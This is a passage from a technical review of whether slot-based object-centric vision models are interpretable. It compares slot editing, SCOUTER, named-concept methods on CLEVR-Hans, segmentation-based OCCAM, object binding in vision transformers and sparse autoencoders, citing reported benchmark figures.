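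Because the decoder processes each slot separately, it can also draw a single slot alone. On CLEVR, the resulting picture typically shows one object, or only background if the slot is spare. For greyscale scenes, Locatello and colleagues published these pictures without applying the decoder mask, so they include parts that the mask would hide. Training multiplies each slot's pixels by the mask before comparing the result with the image, so it has little effect on pixels where the mask is close to zero. A stray shape there may mean nothing. A picture without stray shapes also doesn't show that the slot holds only what is visible, because the decoder may ignore some of the slot's contents.

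The attention masks from the property-prediction model are better evidence. They reached an ARI of 78.0% on full CLEVR, and the model had no decoder, so the need to reconstruct an image can't explain why the masks followed objects. However, the labels were given for each object, so they specified what to count as an object, though not where its edges were.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that such masks can be valuable for debugging and interpreting a model's predictions. But they urge caution about using attention to explain predictions, especially if people can't interpret the input features. In most models with slots, people can't, because the slots attend to an encoder's features and not to pixels. They still consider the attention coefficients a possible step towards more transparent predictions.

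### Changing one slot and watching the picture

Suppose a slot's attention mask covers a red cube. The mask looks the same whether that slot or a neighbouring one holds the cube's colour. But if someone replaces the slot with one from an image of a blue cube, the decoded cube turns blue only if the colour was in that slot. Everything else stays fixed, so any change in the output comes from the replacement, which makes an intervention stronger evidence than a picture. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about transformers in general. Attention maps show correlations and can suggest hypotheses, but establishing causes requires an intervention such as removing a component.

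Some supporters accept this test. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) argues that if a model stores objects separately, a user should be able to edit a scene one object at a time.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation*, trained a model to edit slots on instruction. During training, they shifted, rescaled or recoloured a whole image and described the change in six numbers. Small networks turned these numbers into vectors and added them to the slots, and the model learned to decode the altered slots into the changed image. After training, a user gives an object's position and an instruction, and the model edits only the slot whose mask is centred closest to that position.

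It isn't obvious that training on whole images should teach a model to edit single objects. Write $\hat O_k$ for what slot $k$ contributes to the reconstruction and $O_k$ for the true pixels of its object. The error for the whole image is then

$$\Big\|\sum_k(\hat O_k-O_k)\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|\hat O_k-O_k\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(\hat O_i-O_i)\cdot(\hat O_j-O_j).$$

If each slot uses only its own object's pixels, the last sum is zero and the error splits into one error per object. Training on whole images then amounts to training on single objects. The derivation assumes clean masks, which Kim and colleagues encourage with a learned filter on the attention maps.

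When the masks weren't clean, the edits failed as this reasoning predicts. Edits to one object also disturbed its neighbours, and recoloured objects turned grey because their slots included some of the grey background. The same method also worked poorly when Kim and colleagues applied it to SLATE, whose transformer decoder processes all the slots together. These failures make the successes more convincing because they show that the test can give a negative result.

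Kim and colleagues also compared edited scenes with the correct results, which few others do. They rendered 1,500 test cases, each with an original scene, an instruction and the scene that should result. The squared error was about 4.5 times as high on the edited scenes as on the originals, so the edits worked but lost accuracy. In another test, they changed an object and changed it back eight times. With the basic training method, the slot ended at a distance of 50.8 from where it began. Two additions to the training, a "change nothing" instruction and a penalty for failing to return to the original slot, reduced this distance to 0.25.

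The full training method also made the slots easier to read. A small classifier predicted colour from them with an F1 score (a balance of missed and false detections) of 78.2%, against 63.5% for slots from a model trained without the editing task. Shape prediction also improved, from 59.1% to 73.0%, although no instruction had involved shape. Slots trained only for reconstruction are therefore less readable than they could be.

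Gandhi and colleagues edit slots without training for editing. They add the red-to-blue direction to the slot of a different red object, and the decoded object turns blue. In their examples, this works with both the simple decoder from 2020 and much more powerful diffusion decoders, which produce an image by gradually removing noise.

Akan and Yemez remove, replace and add objects in COCO photographs by deleting, swapping and inserting slots. In one example, a cow from one picture replaces an object in another. They score the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. Their composed images score 40.6, compared with 64.2 for SlotDiffusion, an earlier model. Their reconstructions of unedited images score 10.9. But FID doesn't measure whether an edit changed only the intended object, and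 Akan and Yemez report that backgrounds shift slightly. The register token may be one reason, because it affects the whole picture and, if the model computes it by averaging the slots, changing one slot changes it. Stable Diffusion can also fill a gap with plausible scenery without help from the slots, so a realistic result isn't good evidence of what the slots contained. Chatzisavvas and colleagues, who edit ClevrTex scenes through their slots, judge the results only by eye.

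*Compositional Video Synthesis by Temporal Object-Centric Learning* (2025) extends this kind of editing to video. Like Akan and Yemez, it describes slots as "discrete, interpretable components". The edits are better evidence that slots are discrete than that they are interpretable, because a user can delete the cow without learning how its slot encodes a cow. The edits also test only the decoder. A model that answers questions passes its slots to other layers, and testing those layers requires measuring each slot's effect on the answer, as *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) begins to do.

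### SCOUTER, a classifier with one slot per class

*SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an image classifier whose attention masks are part of the calculation that produces the answer. Each class has its own slot, so the same slot is used to detect hens in every image. The slots are therefore not exchangeable, as they were in the original module. They also don't compete, because SCOUTER replaces the softmax over slots with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. Several slots can then attend fully to the same spot, and some spots may get no attention from any slot.

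The score for class $l$ is a plain sum over image positions:

$$o_l=\sum_i A_{l,i}\,f_i.$$

Here $A_{l,i}$ is the attention of slot $l$ at position $i$, and $f_i$ is the sum of the entries of the image feature there, which are never negative. No layer comes between the slots and the class scores, so we can calculate how much each position added to a score. However, SCOUTER displays only $A$. If $f_i$ is 10 where a slot's attention is 0.2, and 1 where its attention is 0.9, the faint position adds 2 to the score and the bright one adds only 0.9. Comparing the maps of two classes is safer, because $f_i$ is the same for every class and any difference between their scores comes from the attention.

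A second version reverses the sign of the sum, so its slots highlight evidence against a class. For example, a hen's wattle is evidence that the picture isn't of some other bird. In both versions, a penalty on total attention, with weight $\lambda$, controls the size of the highlighted regions.

Li, Wang and colleagues scored the explanations on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that falls inside a box around the object. The insertion score is high if accuracy rises quickly as pixels are added to an image in order of their claimed importance. The deletion score is low if accuracy falls quickly as pixels are removed in that order. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of disturbing the input, and sensitivity measures how much the disturbance changes the explanation. The table compares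 SCOUTER with three methods that explain an ordinary classifier after training.

| Method | Precision (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.478 | 0.104 | 0.081 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.521 | 0.104 | 0.210 |
| I-GOS | 0.847 | 0.684 | 0.302 | 0.111 | 0.610 |
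| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.061 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.926 | 0.765 | 0.271 | 0.084 | 0.115 |

The insertion and deletion scores are the most relevant, because they measure how the prediction changes when the image is altered. SCOUTER has a large lead on them, but the other methods explained a different classifier, one with an ordinary final layer. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how the two classifiers react to damaged images rather than how good the explanations are.

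Transparency reduced accuracy only slightly on these 100 classes. With the same encoder and λ = 10, SCOUTER classified 79.9% of images correctly, against 80.8% for the ordinary classifier. On 100 bird species, the figures were 73.6% and 75.4%. Training became unstable above 100 classes. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it gets harder to find evidence that appears in every image of a class and in no other class. *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) presents a successor that also uses slots as the classifier, and describes each slot as attending to a single visual concept, such as a pattern or part of an object.

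SCOUTER shows that slot attention can produce a faithful explanation when the output is a simple sum of what the slots collect. It gives less support to the claim that people can read exchangeable object slots as they stand, because its slots represent evidence for classes rather than individual objects. For example, two hens in one photograph would share the hen slot.

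## The view that slots need named concepts before people can read them

A middle position accepts that slots separate objects but denies that people can read them as they are. A slot's mask shows where a cube is, but not which of the slot's 64 numbers store the cube's colour, or whether any single number does. Nothing in the training assigns a meaning to each number, so colour, shape, size and material can all be spread over the same numbers. Each slot is therefore still a distributed representation that is hard to read, though it describes one object instead of a whole scene.

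Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Concept Binder*, rate ordinary slots as only partly inspectable and not revisable by users. Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, object that nothing ties a slot to a real-world concept. A slot for an apple could stand for the fruit, the company or any round thing. Both papers, and several later ones, try to attach names to slots. They differ in where the names come from and whether the model has to use them to make its prediction.

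### Misleading colours in CLEVR-Hans

Many of these proposals use CLEVR-Hans, a benchmark that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting introduced in 2021. It sorts CLEVR scenes into classes by rules about their objects, and its training images contain deliberately misleading cues. In the three-class version, CLEVR-Hans3, an image belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. Colour is not part of the rule, but every large cube of this class is grey in the training and validation images. In the test images it can be any colour, so a model that relies on large grey cubes does well in validation and badly in the test. CLEVR-Hans7 adds four classes with rules about the number and position of objects.

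Suppose a model classifies a training image correctly and highlights the slot with the large grey cube. It has picked the right object, but a person still can't tell whether it used the shape or the colour.

*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) describes OCEAN, a classifier that gives explanations of this kind. Two software agents take turns choosing a slot and proposing a class. The network that proposes the class receives only the slots chosen so far. In the main version, the agents stop when both propose the same class with more than 70% confidence, after two or three choices on average. For an image of the first class, one agent might choose the large cube and the other the large cylinder, and the explanation would be the pictures of those two objects. Training requires class labels but no labels for individual objects.

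In a survey, participants correctly guessed OCEAN's prediction from its explanation alone every time. With LIME, a standard method that alters parts of an image to see which ones matter, they were right 100% of the time on CLEVR-Hans7 and 92% on Multi-dSprites. They rated OCEAN 4.5 out of 5 on average and LIME 4.0. But OCEAN relied on the planted cue in CLEVR-Hans3, where its accuracy was 78.5% with the cue and 52.6% without it. Teoh and colleagues attribute this partly to slots that mix correlated colours, sizes and shapes, and they suggest dividing objects into attributes as a next step. Participants rated whether the explanations would help them find errors, giving OCEAN 4.3 and LIME 4.2, but the survey didn't ask them to find this error.

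### Splitting a slot into codes

SysBinder, a model by Singh and colleagues, uses slot attention to give each object a slot and divides each slot into blocks. A further mechanism encourages different blocks to store different properties, such as colour in one and size in another, but the blocks are still unnamed vectors.

The Neural Concept Binder replaces these vectors with codes. Once SysBinder has learned to reconstruct images, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors that each block has produced across many images. The system stores typical vectors from each cluster together with the cluster's number. Write $z_i^j$ for block $j$ of slot $i$ in a new image, $e_l^j$ for the stored vectors of that block, and $v_l^j$ for their cluster numbers. The code is the cluster number of the closest stored vector:

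$$c_i^j = v_{l^*}^j, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l\, d(e_l^j, z_i^j),$$

where $d$ is a distance. If block C of the cube's slot is closest to a vector from cluster 4, the slot gets the code C4. A person can then ask for examples of C4, see that they are all grey, and call the code "grey". They can also replace the block with a typical vector from another cluster and look at the decoded picture. A separate classifier predicts the image's class from the codes.

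The codes preserve most of the information. At most 16 codes replace 2,048 numbers, yet a classifier trained on 2,000 labelled CLEVR examples predicted object properties with 97.3% accuracy from the codes, compared with 98.9% from the full vectors. With only 20 examples, the classifier was more accurate using the codes, at 88.6% against 79.1%.

Naming the codes is less straightforward. For a class with the rule "large, gray cube", the explanation of the classifier had five codes. Three stood for grey, one for large, and one covered both red and grey objects. Stammer and colleagues summarise this as "a large gray object". The cube shape is missing, so either the classifier ignored it or the explanation left it out.

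A user can correct the codes by merging two clusters that both represent purple, deleting a misplaced example or adding new examples. To test such corrections, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Sudoku, which replaces the digits of a Sudoku with pictures of objects. Every 1 might be a yellow sphere, and one misread object can make the puzzle unsolvable. With ten examples per digit, about half the puzzles were solved using the uncorrected codes, about 61% using slots trained with property labels, and none using SysBinder's own discrete codes. Simulated human corrections improved the results substantially, especially when there were few examples. GPT-4's corrections helped when there were few examples but made results worse when there were more, because it removed or merged too many codes.

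On CLEVR-Hans3, a neural classifier that used the codes performed about as well as an earlier model that needed property labels. It also learned to rely on grey. Setting the codes for grey to zero reduced this reliance more than retraining the classifier with a penalty for using grey. This is the best evidence here that names allow people to correct an error, since nobody can switch off "grey" in an ordinary slot without first finding where it is stored. But the researchers knew which cue to look for, and the experiments don't show whether a user who didn't know would have found it.

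### Matching slots to labelled objects

Dedhia and Jha provide the names during training instead. Each training image comes with a list of its objects and their properties, such as a large grey metal cube at a certain position. The list doesn't state which slot holds which object. One network turns each entry in the list into a vector $b_n$, and another maps each slot to a vector $a_k$ in the same space. The score for how well an image and a list match is

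$$S=\sum_n \max_k\; a_k\cdot b_n .$$

The model matches each entry with its closest slot, and several entries can share a slot. Training raises each image's score with its own list relative to its scores with other images' lists, and also teaches the model to reconstruct the image's features. After training, the slot for the grey cube lies close to the description of a grey cube. A person can then look up what a slot holds, or search a collection of images for slots that fit a description.

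Dedhia and Jha trained a small vision transformer on these slots to classify CLEVR-Hans images. It was more accurate than one trained on image patches, with either few or many training examples. Labelling the objects in 100 scenes brought accuracy to within 3% of the accuracy with the full set of labels.

The transformer receives the slot vectors but not their names, so correcting a name would not change the prediction. To explain a prediction, Dedhia and Jha highlight the slots that received the most attention in the transformer's last layer. When the slots had been trained without labels, the highlighted ones had little or nothing to do with the class rule. With labels, the transformer gave more attention to the relevant objects, but the highlighted slots were still wrong or ambiguous for some correct predictions. Dedhia and Jha didn't test whether people would notice or could repair such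 cases.

The labels also change how the slots divide the image. On COCO photographs, adding labels raised class-level mBO from 26.5 to 32.1 but instance-level mBO only from 27.2 to 28.1, so the slots' match to labelled categories improved more than their match to individual objects. In one photograph, several bowls and a spoon share a slot. The names for that slot describe the whole group, so a person can't tell which property belongs to which bowl.

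### Cases and rules

Named concepts explain more about a prediction if the model has to use them to make it. de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, trained small networks on property labels to predict each slot's colour, shape and other properties. A symbolic program then receives only these predicted properties and classifies the image by comparing it with stored cases.

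The program starts from a default class. A stored case can defeat another if it belongs to a different class and has all the other's features plus at least one more, with no simpler case of its own class in between. The program ignores any case with a feature that the new image lacks. In one example, the new image contains a large cylinder and a large cube but no small sphere, and the default is class 0. A stored case with a large cylinder belongs to the other class, so it defeats the default. A case with both a large cylinder and a large cube belongs to class 0, so it defeats the cylinder case. The program ignores two more cases because they contain a small sphere. With the cylinder case defeated, the default stands, and the program outputs class 0.

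A person could follow this argument and dispute a case or a misread property, but de Olim Gaul and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes difficult with many cases. They merged similar cases to reduce the number, but their largest model still used over 900. They didn't test whether people could find or correct errors.

The table shows their results and those of Teoh and colleagues on CLEVR-Hans3. ResNet18 is an ordinary image classifier without slots. OC-NAL learns logical rules about the named properties from ten examples per class, and NS-CL passes the properties to a neural network.

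| Tested by | Model | Accuracy with the cue (%) | Accuracy without the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues | ResNet18 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues | Slot attention and a small neural classifier | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues | OC-NAL | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues | NS-CL | 98.9 | 82.4 |
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues | Case-based reasoning | 75.6 | 75.1 |
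| Teoh and colleagues | ResNet18 | 93.1 | 60.9 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Slot attention and a small neural classifier | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Teoh and colleagues | OCEAN | 78.5 | 52.6 |

The scores of the case-based model and OC-NAL hardly changed when the cue disappeared, which de Olim Gaul and colleagues take as a sign that symbolic reasoning learns more general rules. But NS-CL also works with named properties, and it lost 16 points. In Teoh and colleagues' experiments, a neural classifier without named properties lost only one point and scored higher on the test than any other model in the table. That classifier also used slots, so mixed-up slots can't fully explain OCEAN's failure.

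The baselines also differ too much between the two papers to support a firm conclusion. On CLEVR-Hans7, ResNet18 scored 83.5% for Teoh and colleagues but 29.4% for de Olim Gaul and colleagues, even though the second group had removed one of the classes. Named properties do make it easier to see that a model has relied on a misleading cue, but these results don't establish that they protect the model from such cues.

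### Learning names from the final answer

Because property labels are expensive, *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) tries to do without them by giving the model a logic program and the correct final answers. For each slot, the model, DeepObjectLog, estimates the probability that the slot holds an object and the probability of each possible name. The program then adds up the probabilities of all combinations that lead to a given answer.

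Suppose a model has to predict the sum of the digits in an image that contains up to two digits, each 0 or 1. Slot 1 holds an object with probability 0.9 and, if it does, the digit is a 1 with probability 0.8. The corresponding probabilities for slot 2 are 0.8 and 0.5. The sum is 2 only if both slots hold a 1, so its probability is (0.9 × 0.8) × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.288. If the correct answer is 2, training raises all four probabilities, although nobody has labelled either digit.

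On images with up to three handwritten digits, DeepObjectLog gave the right sum for 94.3% of familiar combinations of digits and 90.0% of new ones. Slot attention with an ordinary neural classifier scored 98.9% and 13.3%. However, DeepObjectLog identified every object and digit correctly in only 65.5% of images with new combinations, so in about a quarter of all new-combination images it reached the right sum despite getting at least one object or digit wrong.

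In a test with playing cards, the model learned to recognise hands such as a pair from the hand's label alone. It classified 97.9% of hands correctly, compared with 99.3% for slot attention with a neural classifier, but named all the cards correctly in only 32.0% of images. The rules depend only on which cards have the same rank, so if the model calls every king an ace and every ace a king, its answers are still correct and its explanations are still logical. Labelling the cards in 1% of the training images raised the share of images with all names correct to 99.6%. However, someone has to check the names to find the error, because the accuracy of the final answers doesn't reveal it. Colamonaco and colleagues measured the names against known labels and did not study whether users would catch the mistake.

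### Object-centric concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named properties from which a model must compute its prediction. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to objects in photographs. Its system finds the objects with either Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on labelled objects from COCO, or SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, rather than with slots. It crops a box around each object, then uses SpLiCE to describe each crop and the whole image with a small set of weighted words. SpLiCE is based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A linear layer turns the combined weights into class scores.

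One of their datasets is COCOLogic, which sorts photographs into ten classes using logical rules about objects. "Pair of Pets", for example, requires exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the cut-outs might produce the words "cat" and "dog". The linear layer multiplies each word's weight by a learned number for the class and adds up the results, so a person can see how much each word contributed.

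A concept bottleneck that described only the whole image reached 58.8% on COCOLogic. Adding objects raised this to 62.4% with SAM and 68.8% with Mask R-CNN. Allowing more words for the whole image raised it only to 60.0%, so adding objects helped more than adding vocabulary. Steinmann and colleagues didn't compare their system with an opaque classifier. Colamonaco and colleagues made that comparison for DeepObjectLog on the same dataset and found it about as accurate as DINOSAUR with an ordinary neural classifier.

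The system needs no new labels for objects or concepts, only class labels for the linear layer, but it relies on models that other people trained on very large datasets, and it inherits those models' mistakes. Small cut-outs often produce irrelevant words, and Steinmann and colleagues cite findings that bottlenecks that take their concept names from such models can perform well even when the names agree poorly with experts' labels. They show examples of how a person could inspect the words but don't test whether anyone can find or correct an error.

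If the system adds up the words for all the objects, the total doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape, so the superposition catastrophe returns even though the units now have names. Keeping a separate list of words for each object avoids this, but with three objects per image it lowered accuracy on COCOLogic from 68.8% to 66.3%.

### Do the names do all the work?

The explanation "this image has a large cube and a large cylinder, so it belongs to the first class" doesn't mention slots. A detector that names objects could produce the same sentence. One could therefore object that the explanation depends on the names, and that slots are just one way to obtain them. Steinmann and colleagues' system supports this objection, since it explains its predictions object by object without slots.

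Two comparisons suggest that slots help a model assign the right names. Colamonaco and colleagues gave the same logic program to a network without slots, with a separate pair of classifiers for each possible object. On new combinations of digits, it named everything correctly in 23.8% of images, compared with 65.5% for DeepObjectLog. Dedhia and Jha compared slots with the objects' true bounding boxes, using the same lists of properties for both. Slots were better at matching images to their lists, probably because a box around one object often includes part of another. But a method that provides accurate outlines without slots might do just as well, and neither comparison measured whether people understood the explanations better.

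The names also depend on the object units, as the added-up word lists show. When the card model labels a king as an ace, someone can catch the mistake by comparing the name with the card under the slot's mask. The mask doesn't help in CLEVR-Hans, because it covers the right cube whether the model uses the cube's shape or its colour. Only separate names for shape and colour can reveal which one the model uses. The objection is right that slots are replaceable, but names alone are not enough, because they have to be attached to the right objects and the prediction has to depend on them.

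## The view that object-like units are better obtained without slots

Steinmann and colleagues explained predictions object by object without using slots, so slots may be unnecessary. Some researchers would separate the objects in the pixels, before any network encodes them. Others would leave the network unchanged because they think its distributed features are easier to interpret than advocates of slots assume.

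Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue for separating objects in the image's pixels instead of in slots. They define the field's aim as representing each object without influence from the background or other objects. They argue that slot researchers have mostly measured how well masks match objects, and that there is little evidence for the promised benefits of slots, such as learning from fewer examples. Segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, now produce better masks than slot methods do. Any image encoder can then process each outlined object alone, and nobody has to set the number of objects in advance.

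### Cutting out objects before encoding them

Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrate this with OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), a classifier they built from existing models without further training. A segmentation model first divides the image into masks. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to the mask, and enlarges the crop to the original image size. An encoder such as CLIP converts each crop into a vector and estimates the probability of every class. OCCAM then selects one crop as the foreground object and outputs the class predicted for it.

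If the image shows a polar bear on dirt, the bear's vector can't encode the dirt's colour, because masking happens before encoding and the encoder never receives those pixels. But enlarging the cut-outs also removes information that might be useful, such as an object's size. A large cube and a small cube produce similar cut-outs, so the cut-outs alone couldn't support the CLEVR-Hans rule about large cubes. A system would have to store each object's size and position separately.

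A variant avoids this by giving the encoder the whole image, with the mask as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds, the variant scored 89.1%, compared with 96.0% for grey cut-outs. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the background still affects it slightly.

### Better masks, and the problem of choosing one

Rubinstein and colleagues compared masks from slot models and segmentation models on MOVi-E, a set of synthetic scenes that each contain 11 to 23 realistic scanned objects. Of the three slot models, FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also trains its encoder, had the highest mBO, at 29.9. HQES, a segmentation model that outlines objects without naming them, reached 63.8, and SAM reached 69.7. Neither HQES nor SAM had trained on these scenes.

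The gap in FG-ARI is much smaller, with FT-DINOSAUR at 71.1, HQES at 87.2 and SAM at 84.7. This is probably partly because mBO penalises loose outlines, while FG-ARI ignores any background inside a mask. A mask made of four square patches, each 16 pixels wide, covers 1,024 pixels. It scores only 576/1,024, or 0.56, around a square object 24 pixels wide, even though the slot has found the right object. The slot models therefore find objects better than an mBO of 29.9 suggests, but they still score lower on both measures.

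Unlike the slot models, the segmentation models were trained with object masks. HQES learned from 151,000 images with annotated masks, and SAM from 11 million images with masks. Rubinstein and colleagues call HQES sample-efficient, which is fair given the number of images but less so once the work of outlining the objects is included.

Better masks also led to better classification. One part of ImageNet-D tests classifiers on images of objects with misleading backgrounds. Using SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, OCCAM classified 78.5% of these images correctly with HQES masks and 71.5% with FT-DINOSAUR masks.

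These scores depend on choosing the right cut-out, since a photograph of a bird may also produce cut-outs of branches, leaves and sky. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two selection methods. The first has five CLIP models classify every cut-out and picks the cut-out whose predictions are most confident on average. The second picks the cut-out with the highest probability for the true class, which requires knowing that class in advance. They include the second method to separate the quality of the masks from the difficulty of choosing among them, and don't propose it for practical use. The table shows results for both methods, using CLIP with grey cut-outs. The Waterbirds column gives accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst.

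| Source of masks | Choice of cut-out | Waterbirds (%) | ImageNet-9, random backgrounds (%) | ImageNet-D, backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole image) | None | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | By confidence | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | By true label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | By confidence | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| HQES | By true label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The main comparison by Rubinstein and colleagues uses the true-label scores for CLIP, and presumably for SigLIP too, since its scores of 78.5% and 71.5% come from the same comparison. Using the true label can help more than finding the right object would. If an image has twenty cut-outs, a piece of bark that happens to resemble the right bird is enough for a correct answer. Rubinstein and colleagues consider the procedure, with HQES masks, a close approximation to classifying the true foreground object.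 But the results without the label are a better guide to what OCCAM can do in practice. There, HQES still beats the slot model in every case, though on ImageNet-9 both do worse than CLIP without masks.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two ways of choosing ranked foreground objects above background almost equally well, at 90.1% and 89.6% (chance is 50%). The large differences in the table therefore show that a method can choose well on ordinary photographs and still fail when backgrounds are misleading.

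Cut-outs are also useful for checking explanations of a model's errors. The CounterAnimals dataset contains animals against typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate on the unusual images, a gap the dataset is meant to attribute to the backgrounds. But when Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, using HQES masks and the true label, a gap of 8.5 points remained. They conclude that the unusual images may simply be harder. A heat map over the animal couldn't have shown this, because it doesn't measure how the model performs without the background.

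### What slot models still offer

The most familiar reply from slot researchers is that their models, such as the one from Locatello and colleagues, learn to find objects without mask labels. This matters when nobody has outlined the objects, or when the aim is to understand how a system could discover objects by itself. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to avoid labels when models trained on them already work so well. They add that even infants use cues such as motion and depth and don't learn from still images alone. On inspection, Rubinstein and colleagues seem right, because training a model without labels doesn't make its masks easier to read.

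End-to-end training is a better argument for slots. In OCCAM, the segmentation model determines what counts as an object, and the classifier's errors can't change that. A slot model can learn its units together with its task, as the 2020 property-prediction model did. In practice, "end to end" often describes only part of a model. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) applies the phrase to two video slot models, VideoSAUR and SlotContrast, but both take their input from a frozen copy of DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and learn by reconstructing DINOv2's features.

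Slots also suit video, because a model can carry them from one frame to the next to follow an object. OCCAM works on single images, so using it on video would require matching its cut-outs across frames. But later versions of SAM can track objects through video, so slots have an advantage here over OCCAM more than over segmentation in general.

Robot control provides some of the clearest measured benefits of slots, such as the higher success rate that Li, Chapin and colleagues found. However, they compared slots with a single DINO vector per camera, which had no separate object units. An experiment that answers Rubinstein and colleagues would need to give the same controller a vector for each segmented object. That controller might succeed as often, but it would be slower if it had to run the encoder once per object.

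### Object binding in ordinary vision transformers

The other challenge to slots begins with networks that nobody designed to separate objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen network's internal vectors, to judge whether two image patches belong to the same object. With $x$ and $y$ for the vectors of the two patches, the best probe estimates this probability as

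$$p = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right),$$

where the learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce each vector to a smaller one, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.

The probe works because it multiplies information from the two patches. Suppose one number in each patch's vector is +1 for patches of a cube and −1 for patches of a ball. The product is +1 when both patches belong to the same object and −1 when they don't. A probe that only adds the numbers gets 2 for two cube patches, −2 for two ball patches and 0 for one of each, so no single threshold separates same-object pairs from different-object pairs. Additive probes also did much worse in the experiments.

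On DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of patch pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". It reached 84.2% on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Binding ability therefore depends on how a transformer learns. It also involves more than recognizing classes, because the probe did better than one that compares the predicted class of each patch.

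To test whether the binding information is useful, Li, Salehi and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. A segmentation layer trained on the altered vectors separated individual objects less accurately, and its overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving every patch the true average for its object raised the score to 37.0%. They suggest that strengthening binding through training might make explicit modules such as slot attention unnecessary. But they tested only segmentation, and write that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

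The binding signal has limits that an average accuracy hides. In an image with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the cars from one another, but the later layers increasingly grouped them together as cars. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal also weakens with distance. The probability that a probe assigns two patches of one object to the same object is roughly

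$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the patches. On COCO photographs with DINOv3, the next version of the encoder, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The part of the probability above 0.43 thus shrinks by almost two-thirds with every 5.5 patches. On ADE20K, another collection of photographs, accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for very small objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at telling two objects apart if they belonged to the same class. Partly hidden objects were no harder once Singal had accounted for their size.

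Even a perfect probe would only classify pairs of patches, so the patches would still have to be grouped to show a person an object. Slot attention can group them using DINO features, and did so better than k-means in the tests by Joy and colleagues. The results of Li, Salehi and colleagues may therefore be as much an explanation of why slots work on photographs as a reason not to use them. They also suggest that slots could inherit the encoder's weaknesses with large objects and with several objects of one class.

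### Sparse autoencoders

Knowing that a patch belongs to the cube doesn't reveal what its vector represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to make such vectors readable without changing the network. They rest on the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers call this superposition, which is a different matter from the superposition catastrophe. An SAE converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

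$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the size of the entries in $z$, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with only a few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that one entry will then represent stripes and another wings.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small study of an aircraft classifier, expanded the 768 numbers at each image position into 8,192 entries. Several entries matched recognisable parts, such as the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were harder to name. One responded only on Boeing 737s, mainly to the rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engine, so it could mean "landing gear" or "737". The entries also give only a rough location,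 because the classifier's last grid is only seven by seven.

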